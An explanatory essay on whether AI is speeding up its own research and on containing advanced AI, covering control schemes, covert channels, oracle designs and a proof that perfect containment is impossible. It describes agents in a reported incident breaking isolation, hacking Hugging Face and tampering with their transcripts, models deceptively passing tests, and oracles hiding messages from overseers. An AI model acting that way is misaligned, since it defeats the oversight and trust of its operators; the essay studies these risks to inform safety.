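If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra divides progress into two sources, better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to advance three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

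Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that research effort is the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute. This is the case in the previous section where the elasticity of substitution is 1 and the two inputs have equal weight. If compute stays the same, doubling research effort takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the gain from AI has to keep growing to maintain the pace. This brings Cotra's estimate of the labour needed to about 10 times, close to the 12 times in Anthropic's staff polls.

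The match offers only limited reassurance, because both numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. If labour and compute substitute less easily than Cotra assumes, the labour gain must be even larger. Still, the calculation shows how employees could feel ten times faster while their company's models improve only twice as fast.

### Choosing experiments

Since compute limits research, an AI system that chose better experiments would be worth more than one that only wrote code faster. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill in *TasteVal* on eight AI research tasks, including selecting training data and defending models against malicious prompts. The model under test planned experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at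 OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and gave them the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one AI chip.

The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, the model would need about 17 hours of chip time to match a result that took the expert 40. An average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert, and most of the difference was the expert's salary.

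This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The models' final scores, relative to the experts', have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Models are therefore reaching good results much sooner, but their final results are not improving any faster than before.

Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI model to label 540 final submissions, and none contained a component new to the research literature. Most of the more efficient runs combined known methods. The human submissions were similar: 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a standard recipe and 8% changed an existing method. A short contest may therefore leave little room for anyone to invent something new. The best experts had one clear advantage. They began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude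 Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

TasteVal also gives researchers a quick and reliable score for each attempt, whereas much real research involves working out what to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts the models were compared with had been able to see their scores.

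### Open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues, whose study Salvaggio cited, tested an AI agent on research where nobody supplies a score. They gave the agent six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing time to answer each of two research questions from unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The researchers who wrote the submissions then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent could not look up the original findings because they were not public. The graders had spent months on the same question.

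The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without help. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other was supposed to design a method for detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. After several attempts failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it had tried could work, which its expert reviewer called "a huge leap".

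AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Each finished with more than half its budget for model use unspent.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have overtaken. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on a repeat of one question.

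The age of the model cannot be the whole explanation, because Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8. On TasteVal it was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts, a difference well within the margin of error. A model can therefore come close to expert performance when it has a score to improve, yet fail badly when it has to decide what would count as a good answer. This is a serious weakness in an automated researcher, but nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies requires that kind of judgment. If most of their progress comes from improving results on known measures, AI could speed it up a great deal even if it never writes an acceptable conference paper.

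Other tests also suggest that models have weaker research judgement than human researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched human work in broad direction but fell far behind in the choice of concrete approach. This test treats human choices as the standard, so it would penalise a good idea that no researcher had published.

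### How strong the loop has to be

Even a large speed-up need not sustain itself. METR's estimate describes a company that was also hiring people and buying chips, whereas a self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how much each improvement in AI would have to add to research for that to happen. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

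(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of AI capability) × (gain in AI capability per unit of software efficiency) > 1

The first quantity is roughly the r of earlier sections, with compute counted among the research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the third quantity at 6.5, so each doubling of software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. The pace will fall unless that gain roughly doubles research effort. The threshold is therefore about 1/6.5, or a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on the index.

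They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. If that is correct, the gain is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. At 9%, doubling software efficiency increases research effort by only about half, so the acceleration would fade.

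Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would put the loop further below the threshold. But if r were 1.9, near the highest central estimate for language models, the threshold would drop to about 8%, and a 9% gain per point would be enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the authors expect the gain per point to be rising. Between April and October 2026, the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff rose from fourfold to twelvefold. At 15% per point, a tripling corresponds to about eight points, so if the best internal model gained fewer than eight points in that time, the reports would imply a gain above the threshold. However, the two reports came from different kinds of survey, and a gain in labour overstates the gain in research as a whole because experiments still need compute.

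Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones. Its comparison of two periods also cannot show whether the pace keeps rising or doubled and then leveled off.

The data therefore support claim 1, at least at Anthropic and for tasks with clear answers. On claim 2, they show that AI contributes more to its own improvement than before. That contribution is probably still too small for the process to sustain itself, but the uncertainty is large enough that it could already be close. The data do not support claims 3 or 4. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. Claim 2 asserts that it does, but nobody has yet measured this.

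## Why an intelligence explosion calls for containment

Nobody has shown that AI progress will compound, let alone end in superintelligence, yet many people who study the question want containment to be ready in advance. Containment means keeping an AI system from affecting the world, or gaining resources, except in ways its operators allow. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) write that containment should also protect what people observe during tests. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human abilities in every area.) A system that can edit its own logs can control what its operators see. People therefore need containment before they know whether a system is dangerous, because they need trustworthy tests to find out.

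### From explosion to containment

The case for containment has five steps, some of which do not depend on an intelligence explosion. In the table, claim 1 is that AI speeds up AI research, claim 2 is that this speed-up is self-reinforcing, claim 3 is that the process ends in superintelligence, and claim 4 is that it takes months or less.

| Step | Claims it needs | If progress is gradual |
|---|---|---|
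| People cannot yet verify a system's aims | None | Still holds |
| More resources and continued operation help with almost any aim | None, but the system must be able to plan | Still holds |
| Each generation may pass its flaws to the next | Claim 1 | Holds, with more time to find the flaws |
| Capability may rise a lot between one check and the next | Claim 1 with a very large speed-up; claims 2 and 4 make it worse | Mostly fails |
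| A mistake may be impossible to undo | Claim 3 | Weaker, because less capable systems give earlier warnings |

An AI system's aims are hard to verify because it may behave well in a test either because it has the aims its makers wanted or because passing the test serves different ones. Babcock and colleagues expect a system that knows about a test to try to pass it, even if it lacks the property the test is meant to detect. They also point out that tests to find out whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

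The computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks that Bostrom exaggerates the difficulty of giving AI acceptable aims. *Superintelligence 20*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes his argument that understanding human ethics is one of the easier problems in AI, since a system clever enough to manipulate people would need that understanding anyway. Davis would choose a group of admirable people who have died, so that the AI cannot change their minds, and tell it to do nothing they would have seriously disapproved of.

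Today's models can explain human morality quite well, so Davis was largely right about understanding. But a system can understand a rule without following it. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

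The step about resources can apply even to an AI with no desire for power. Babcock and colleagues imagine an AI whose only aim is a high score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game, and the AI could use these to set the score to the largest number that fits in the game's memory. The software that passes the score to the AI may have room for a larger number, so the AI could get a higher score by breaking into the computer that runs the game. By then it would have escaped twice, gained an enormous number of points for each escape, and perhaps found the internet.

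Babcock and colleagues concede that not every set of aims creates these incentives. An AI whose only aim was to finish a small task within the hour would have little use for another data centre. The danger is greater when an aim is open-ended and the system can plan far ahead.

Flaws can pass from one generation to the next because AI systems now prepare training data, write tests and check code for their successors. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, could "poison" this work. Ord adds that a single such system might deliberately corrupt every later one. Like its makers, though, it could not easily verify its successor's aims, so its sabotage might fail. Even then, the successor would not necessarily have the aims people wanted.

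The time between checks matters because careful evaluation is slow. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. At ten times today's pace, models would make about two years' worth of current progress in that time, and the assessment would describe systems long out of date. A large speed-up would be enough to cause this, even if progress did not keep accelerating.

Some critics deny that mistakes would be hard to undo. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who suggests shutting down the power station if necessary, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who expects people to keep reprogramming AI whenever they dislike its decisions. In his talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom argues that people may come to depend on a system too much to turn it off, and asks where the internet's off switch is. He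 adds that chimpanzees have not switched off humanity because humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent system could do the same.

Clegg's remedy works for a system that runs in one building and nobody depends on. Containment tries to preserve the first condition. Chan and colleagues fear that more capable systems could keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that people would struggle to remove.

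If progress is gradual, the case for containing individual systems during testing is almost as strong, because it rests mainly on uncertainty about their aims. But slowing the whole process becomes much less urgent.

### How faster progress weakens oversight

Ord expects AI-driven research to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Safety research, deliberation inside the company and the public's efforts to understand what is happening could all fall behind. He also worries about larger jumps in capability between released models, because there may then be no moderately powerful systems whose harms people can learn from before much more powerful ones arrive.

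Faster progress would also widen the gap between the leading company and its rivals. At ten times today's pace, a competitor four months behind would be missing more than three years of progress at the current rate. Ord thinks this would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Chan and colleagues also worry that as people do less of the research, human overseers will have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to recognise them. AI systems could do some of the checking, but nobody yet knows how to rely on them for this, and recent generations have become harder to oversee.

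Their example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The company had given about 1,200 agents hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their activity. The agents were not superintelligent, so this kind of failure can happen even if claims 2, 3 and 4 are false.

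The effect of speed will differ between fields. In computer security, AI can help attackers and defenders move equally fast. In biology, it could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could speed up safety research too, and that it may become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general. The share of new AI labour that companies assign to safety will therefore partly determine how far oversight falls behind.

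### Limiting abilities and shaping aims

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides the ways of controlling an AI into two groups. Capability control limits what the system can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants. Containment belongs to capability control. A summary of his chapter by IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of emerging technologies, explains four methods:

- Boxing restricts a system's contact with the outside world, either physically or by limiting the information that goes in and out.
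- Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperation serves its aims.
- Stunting limits its abilities or information, for example with slow hardware, less memory or a narrow set of data.
- Tripwires shut the system down if it tries to break out, gains abilities too quickly or shows suspicious changes in its internal processing.

Bostrom's most elaborate incentive scheme rewards an AI with secret strings of numbers. The developers build the AI to value only these tokens, and they destroy the tokens if it tries to steal them. The first token is worth 99% of everything the AI could ever gain, the second is worth 99% of what remains, and so on. The AI then has little to gain from long-term plots, because almost all the remaining value lies in the next token. If disobeying carries at least a 2% risk of losing that token and cooperating carries less than a 1% risk, the AI does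 better to cooperate.

Even so, the AI might take dangerous precautions to secure its supply in case its operators died, made mistakes or lost their jobs. People might not be able to tell whether its work was helping them. The scheme also assumes that developers can make an AI value exactly what they choose, a problem they have not solved.

The other methods have practical weaknesses. Stunting a system heavily makes it useless, but if the limits are light, the system may overcome them. Developers may grow impatient with tripwires that keep interrupting their work and start to ignore them.

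Motivation selection also takes four forms, according to *Motivation selection method*. Developers could write down the desired rules or goals (direct specification), give the system only modest goals (domesticity), or have it work out what people would value (indirect normativity). They could also start from a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a simulated human brain, and make it more intelligent (augmentation).

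Bostrom treats capability control as a temporary aid because it stops a system from acting on a bad aim without removing the aim. The limits then have to keep working as the system gets better at finding ways around them. In his talk, he predicts that a boxed superintelligence will get out "sooner or later", perhaps by finding a software bug or persuading someone to help. He thinks the only answer is to make it share human values, so that it would be safe even if it escaped. Contained systems may also lose out to unrestricted ones built by less careful developers. *Superintelligence 13* therefore compares capability control to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for something better.

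That delay could be valuable. A simple system may be unable to understand human values, and a superintelligent one may resist changes to its values, so developers would need to shape a system's aims at some stage in between. If claim 4 is true, a system might pass through that stage in weeks, but containment could hold it there for longer. *Superintelligence 14* reports Bostrom's view that developers should look for the set of methods that best suits their situation, rather than choose a single method.

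Any such set burdens developers to some degree. Babcock and colleagues call containment "light" if it takes developers about as much effort as adopting a software library, "medium" if it noticeably slows the work, and "heavy" if it severely reduces the system's usefulness. They thought light containment was enough for the AI of 2016, but probably not for systems that had shown they could improve themselves. AI systems now help to build their successors, so companies have some reason to use more than light containment even though nobody has established claim 2.

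### Confining a much faster mind

The engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could safely use superhuman machines if they confined the machines or built rules into them, and examined the results. Vinge thought this was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine themselves as prisoners at home, with limited access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he argued, such prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, a master who took one minute to read a message would give a prisoner almost two years to plan the next one.

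This prisoner thinks faster than the masters but is no cleverer. Vinge called that "weak superhumanity" and thought a better kind of mind would be a much more profound change. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed might never arrive at a human insight.

The thought experiment leaves out that the masters own the computer. They could pause it while they read, so the prisoner would gain no time. They could also put each question to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier questions. Hutter also pointed out that a faster mind receives less new information per thought. To manipulate someone, the prisoner would probably need to test its plan on that person, who would still take a minute to answer.

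These precautions sacrifice much of the speed that made the system worth having. Vinge raised a similar objection to built-in rules. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and that competition would favour more dangerous machines. He was equally doubtful about bans, because he thought the economic and military advantages of automation were so great that a law against it would only ensure that someone else developed it first.

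### Containing the process

Governments acting together can resist competition more easily than one careful company can. Bostrom's methods contain a system, but governments could also try to contain the process that produces new systems. They could require companies to report on that process, limit how much capabilities can increase over a given period, or order a pause.

Chan and colleagues want companies to start by sharing more information, because they use new systems internally first and might automate most of their research before outsiders noticed. Companies would send governments and independent auditors standard reports on how much of the research AI does, how quickly algorithms are improving, how internal systems have misbehaved, and how spending is divided between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The spending figures would improve estimates of r. Independent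 evaluators could test systems before a company used them internally, or work inside the company, much as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

The next group of proposals would let governments slow the process. Companies might have to show that they could monitor their automated research before expanding it. Data-centre operators could prepare to pause particular AI research workloads, and some tests would have to be run in isolated environments. Chan and colleagues also want tools for verifying international agreements, so that countries would not have to trust their rivals to slow down. Ord's possible restrictions include monthly speed limits, compulsory pauses at set levels of capability and bans on certain approaches to self-improvement.

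A monthly limit on AI progress could make a large difference. With a cap of 10% a month, a measure of progress would at most roughly triple in a year. If growth instead began at 10% a month and rose by ten percentage points every month, as in Ord's example, the measure would rise about 310-fold, even with gains compounded only once a month. But regulators would have to decide what to measure. A 10% rise in a test score and a 10% rise in efficiency are very different amounts of progress, and a company could concentrate on whatever the rule left out. A pause on a particular workload is easier to define, but someone still has to decide when to end it.

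Chan and colleagues worry that governments could abuse these powers. A badly designed rule might let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured. Slowing research would also delay benefits such as medical cures. They ask policymakers to weigh these drawbacks against the danger of an unchecked explosion, but offer no method for doing so. The paper's co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could gain from rules that held back their competitors, though it proposes the strongest reporting and auditing duties for the companies with the most capable systems.

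### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming superintelligent agents. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. In slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from the products that use it and from the gradual spread of those products. Spread takes time because people have to learn new skills and change how they work. In one of his examples, reported by the technology publisher O'Reilly, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users had been using its reasoning models on a given day. Narayanan does not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception.

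If he is right, society would still have years to adapt even if claims 1 and 2 were both true. His argument is a good reason to doubt that a sudden rise in capability would transform the economy within months. It applies less to AI companies, where the developers are also the users and can hand much of their research to new models within months, as Anthropic did. It also applies less to an agent that breaks into another company's computers, which does not have to wait for anyone to adopt it.

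*AI as Normal Technology* also separates capability from power. Humans became powerful through their tools, not through raw intelligence, so a very capable system need not be powerful. This distinction weakens the inference from superintelligence to catastrophe, but it also gives a reason to contain AI, since containment is meant to stop capability from becoming power. The essay favors controls such as auditing, circuit breakers and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Babcock and colleagues also recommend least privilege for their containers. People who disagree completely about superintelligence can therefore agree on many of the precautions for an individual system.

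They disagree more sharply about containing the process. The essay opposes policies that try to keep advanced AI in a few hands, because these concentrate power and create single points of failure. It favors making society resilient to accidents and misuse. Chan and colleagues share some of the concern about power. A state might turn a modest technological lead into a decisive military one, and rivals who saw this coming might attack first. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to manipulate decision-makers, and leaders who had automated the work of government would need fewer people's cooperation to seize control. Perfect containment would prevent none of this, because the superintelligence would still do whatever its few operators allowed.

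*Superintelligence 13* summarises the economist Robin Hanson's view that AIs should keep the peace among themselves through the same institutions that people use, and that this matters more than whether they have the right values. He argues that people trust their neighbours without being sure that they have the same values. His approach needs many systems of comparable strength, so it would be much less secure if an intelligence explosion put one developer far ahead.

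A company can contain a model without keeping it secret, for example by disconnecting it from the internet while still letting auditors examine what it can do. Chan and colleagues want governments to publish key information about the AI they use, and citizens to have timely access to systems that can help them detect and contest abuses. Such access would be hard to combine with tight limits on who may run the most capable models, and the paper does not resolve this conflict.

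## Isolating an AI system, and whether isolation can be guaranteed

Isolation is the form of containment that separates a system from networks and restricts what it can send and receive, as when a company disconnects a model from the internet. Computer scientists were studying the same problem in ordinary software decades before any AI system was capable enough to warrant isolation.

### Programs that must not leak

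*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program, for example to calculate taxes. The customer would have the wrong results as evidence if the program did the job badly, but would usually see no sign that it had passed the data to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem. A solution may stop some programs from working normally, but it must ensure that no confined program can leak data, whatever its code.

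Total isolation, which forbids a program to call any other program, would be enough to confine it. The program must also have no memory from one use to the next, or it could collect data now and pass them on later. Lampson thought total isolation quite impractical, because even reading a file or getting processor time involves the operating system. He therefore allowed calls to programs that the customer trusts, which have to include the operating system, and required that any untrusted program called by a confined one be confined too.

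Such an operating system has to guard three kinds of channel. Storage channels are files and other records that the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for using the program, exist for a good reason, but the owner sees the bill and the amount could carry information. Covert channels were never meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the speed of the whole computer. Lampson pointed out that a message can get through a noisy covert channel however weak the signal is, as long as it is not zero, although it may take a very long time. He also doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

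His remedy was to let the customer decide in advance what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The operating system would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding meaningless activity. In a 1975 reply, summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner found that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert ones seemed to bring an "unreasonable performance penalty".

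Lampson's easier alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. This works better for larger secrets, so it can protect a model's weights from theft but does almost nothing for passwords. At one bit per second, a program would need about 250,000 years to leak a trillion bytes, a plausible size for the weights of a very large model, but only about two minutes to leak a 128-bit encryption key.

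Lampson's program leaks data to an owner who is waiting for it. An AI system might have no outside accomplice, but it could still influence the people who read its output.

### A leakproof world

Chalmers recognised Lampson's problem as a forerunner of his own proposal for a "leakproof singularity". He presented the idea at a conference in October 2009, and Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, lists its rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills", allow no external input, and go slowly. (In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill lets people leave a simulation.)

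Inside the simulation, AI systems could act freely and even design their own successors. People would watch how they behaved in many environments before deciding whether to give them access to the real world. If the systems seemed dangerous, people could leave them in isolation or slow the simulation down. Chalmers opposed switching it off, because if the systems were conscious, this would be "a form of genocide". If the systems seemed benign, people could remove the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later giving them access to their own code.

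He also saw that a perfect seal would make an AI system useless. A system is useful only if it has some effect on people, and even looking at a simulation lets information out. If a perfectly sealed simulation contained a cure for cancer, nobody outside would know.

Information must also be kept out of the simulation, because the people watching it control its exit. A system that knew about them could try to persuade them to open it, for example by describing the diseases it would cure. Chalmers thought that even without a conversation, a superintelligent system with access to human writing could model human psychology well enough to behave, under observation, in whatever way would get it released. He therefore wanted to withhold communication, information about people and, as far as possible, any hint that the simulated world had designers. Some clues would remain, because the world's features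 would reflect its human designers' choices.

Training today's language models on human writing already breaks this rule. Withholding some of that writing is a separate method of containment.

Chalmers concluded that a superintelligent system that wanted to leave a virtual world almost certainly would. But he thought it reasonable to expect at least an initial period of safe observation, while systems are at or somewhat above the human level. The computer that runs the simulation limits how fast the systems inside can think and how far they can improve themselves. Chalmers regarded this as a possible advantage, since people could study early systems without worrying about an intelligence explosion.

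Chalmers also considered a less demanding arrangement, in which one process simulates a simple physical world and another runs the minds of its inhabitants, much as video games do. The inhabitants would find no brains in their simulated bodies, so they would have trouble redesigning themselves. He noted that they would probably conclude that mind and body are separate substances.

Martin Budden, commenting on Wood's account, objected that an intelligence that developed without human contact might be too alien to deal with and would probably regard people as its jailers. Isolation would also weaken the tests. They are meant to show how the system would treat people, but a system that had never encountered people would provide little evidence of that. Letting it encounter them would remove the protection that its ignorance had provided.

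In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned Chalmers's idea into a formal "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He offered the protocol as something that might delay harm, not as a guarantee. According to Chalmers, Yampolskiy also held that people should never release a confined AI, even if they have reason to believe it is benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed, because he thought someone would probably build an unconfined system sooner or later and it would be better if the first one were benign. If Chalmers is right, permanently isolating one system does little good unless everyone else isolates theirs, and isolation is mainly useful for giving people time to test a system before they release it.

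### An AI that only answers questions

A less extreme design lets some information out on purpose. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed the oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. People would benefit from its knowledge without giving it control of any machine. Armstrong and his colleagues still found considerable difficulties with this design. One is that an oracle can affect the world through the people who act on its answers.

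Longer answers make an oracle more useful but give it more ways to cause harm. Suppose chemists have a list of 1,048,576 compounds and want to know which would make the best battery. They number the compounds in binary, which takes twenty digits, and ask the oracle about one digit at a time: "Is the first digit of the best compound's number a 1?" Each answer halves the list. After ten answers, 1,024 compounds remain, and after twenty, only one remains, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

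If the oracle ignored the questions and chose its answers for another purpose, the same twenty answers could convey any one of 1,048,576 messages. The chemists cannot reduce this capacity without also reducing the number of compounds the answers can distinguish. The capacity grows very quickly once an oracle can write text.

| What the oracle may output | Bits | Number of possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
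| One yes-or-no answer | 1 | 2 |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| A line of 60 characters | 285 | about 10⁸⁶ |
| A page of 3,000 characters | 14,265 | about 10⁴²⁹⁴ |

The rows for text are based on an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, and most of the possible outputs are gibberish. These figures are upper limits on what an oracle could communicate, and they are a poor guide to how much harm it could do. Twenty answers can pick a message from a list only if the reader has the same list; otherwise, the reader would see twenty ordinary answers, some of them wrong.

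Limiting an oracle to short answers prevents it from making a long and persuasive argument, but a wrong answer can still be dangerous because people may base important decisions on it. Answering "Is this vaccine safe?" takes only one bit, and a false "yes" could harm everyone who received the vaccine.

*Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* examines an even tighter design that Toby Ord proposed. The oracle can only answer yes or no, and people reset it after every answer, so it has no memory between uses, as Lampson required. The paper concludes that such an oracle may still be able to smuggle out a dangerous message in principle, but that whether it could do so in practice is unclear and depends on how well it could hide its dishonesty.

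Requiring an oracle to answer honestly makes a hidden message easier to detect. If the message has nothing to do with the questions, each answer it requires has an even chance of being true, so a message of twenty answers would include about ten false ones. If people check each answer with a probability of 10%, they have about a 65% chance of catching at least one of the ten, and if they check with a probability of 25%, the chance rises to about 94%. But this works only if the oracle cannot predict which answers people will check, and if people can find out the truth some other way, which they cannot do for the questions where they most need an oracle.

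A different design, the counterfactual oracle, chooses each answer as if nobody would ever read it. Its makers could hide some of its answers at random, score the hidden ones automatically against what later happened, and reward the oracle only for those. The oracle would gain nothing by influencing its readers, because its reward would depend only on answers nobody read. This would work for weather forecasts, which can soon be checked against the actual weather, but not for designing a new drug, because nobody can score the design without looking at it and making the drug. The scheme also works only if its makers can get the system to pursue this reward and nothing else, which was also the difficulty with Bostrom's secret tokens.

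Chalmers thought AI without goals of its own might pose fewer risks, at least if a responsible person controlled it, and could be a useful first step. He did not expect people to stop there. Anthropic went from a chatbot, which was close to an oracle, to agents within three years.

### A proof that containment is impossible

The methods so far reduce risk without removing it. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that no method could remove it, because perfect containment would require a computation that no computer can perform.

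Their argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure can do this for every program and every input. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applied it to the program's own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted. The procedure would be wrong about this program, which would run forever if predicted to stop and stop if predicted to run forever.

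Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as a program, R, that receives the state of the world, D, as input and can act on the world through its output. R must be able to carry out anything that any other program can. The machine is "containable" if some control strategy prevents it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and always reports correctly whether R will do harm when given D. The proof that there can be no such procedure has five steps:

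1. Assume that Harm(R, D) exists and works for every program and input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I in isolation from the outside world and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. T cannot hurt anyone while it is isolated. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs forever.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The verdict "harmful" means that T stops, and the verdict "harmless" means that it runs forever.
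5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and input. Turing and Church proved that nothing can, so the assumption in step 1 is false.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. Goldbach's conjecture is that there is no such number. A perfect checker would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether this version of HaltHarm was dangerous, even though the conjecture has nothing to do with AI or harm.

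Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which extends the result to every property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack. They infer that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligent machine had arrived.

They add an example to show that the difficulty is practical as well as theoretical. People believed that about forty of the tiny programs known as five-state Turing machines would never stop, but had not been able to prove it. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. This is consistent with Turing's result that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single method works for all programs. People may still find the answer for a particular program.

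### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a checker that always reaches a verdict and is never wrong about any program. A more cautious checker could approve only programs it could prove harmless and refuse all others. It would refuse HaltHarm whenever it could not prove in time that T runs forever. Because it would also refuse some harmless programs, it would not meet the definition of containment in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which requires letting harmless programs act. But an operator who mainly wanted to prevent a disaster could accept that. The loss of usefulness might be large, since a checker with very little ability to analyze programs would have to refuse almost everything.

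Operators can also limit how long a program runs. If they end every run after a million steps, they can find out whether T stops within that limit by running it in isolation for that long. A language model suits this approach because it does a limited amount of computation for each token, and the program around it can cap the number of tokens. It remains very hard to predict what people and other machines will do with the output. That difficulty has little to do with the halting problem, since even a program that prints "yes" and stops at once can do harm if "yes" was the wrong answer.

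Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can verify restricted kinds of programs, and that people have used such methods in safety-critical work like train scheduling. But they argue that these methods are no use for superintelligence, because people would want it for open-ended problems such as epidemics and poverty, where its input is the state of the whole world. This is a strong argument against verifying the AI system itself, but operators could verify a much simpler program that controls what passes in and out. A gate that lets through one yes-or-no answer a day can be simple enough to check completely, however complicated the system behind it.

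The most important gap is that isolation does not depend on predicting what a program will do. Lampson had observed that confinement is a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, not a property of the program. A computer with no transmitter and no network cable cannot send an email, and nobody has to analyse its software to know that. The impossibility proof itself relies on isolation, since step 3 assumes that T can do no harm while cut off from the world. Predictions become necessary when people want to use the system's outputs and have to decide which are safe.

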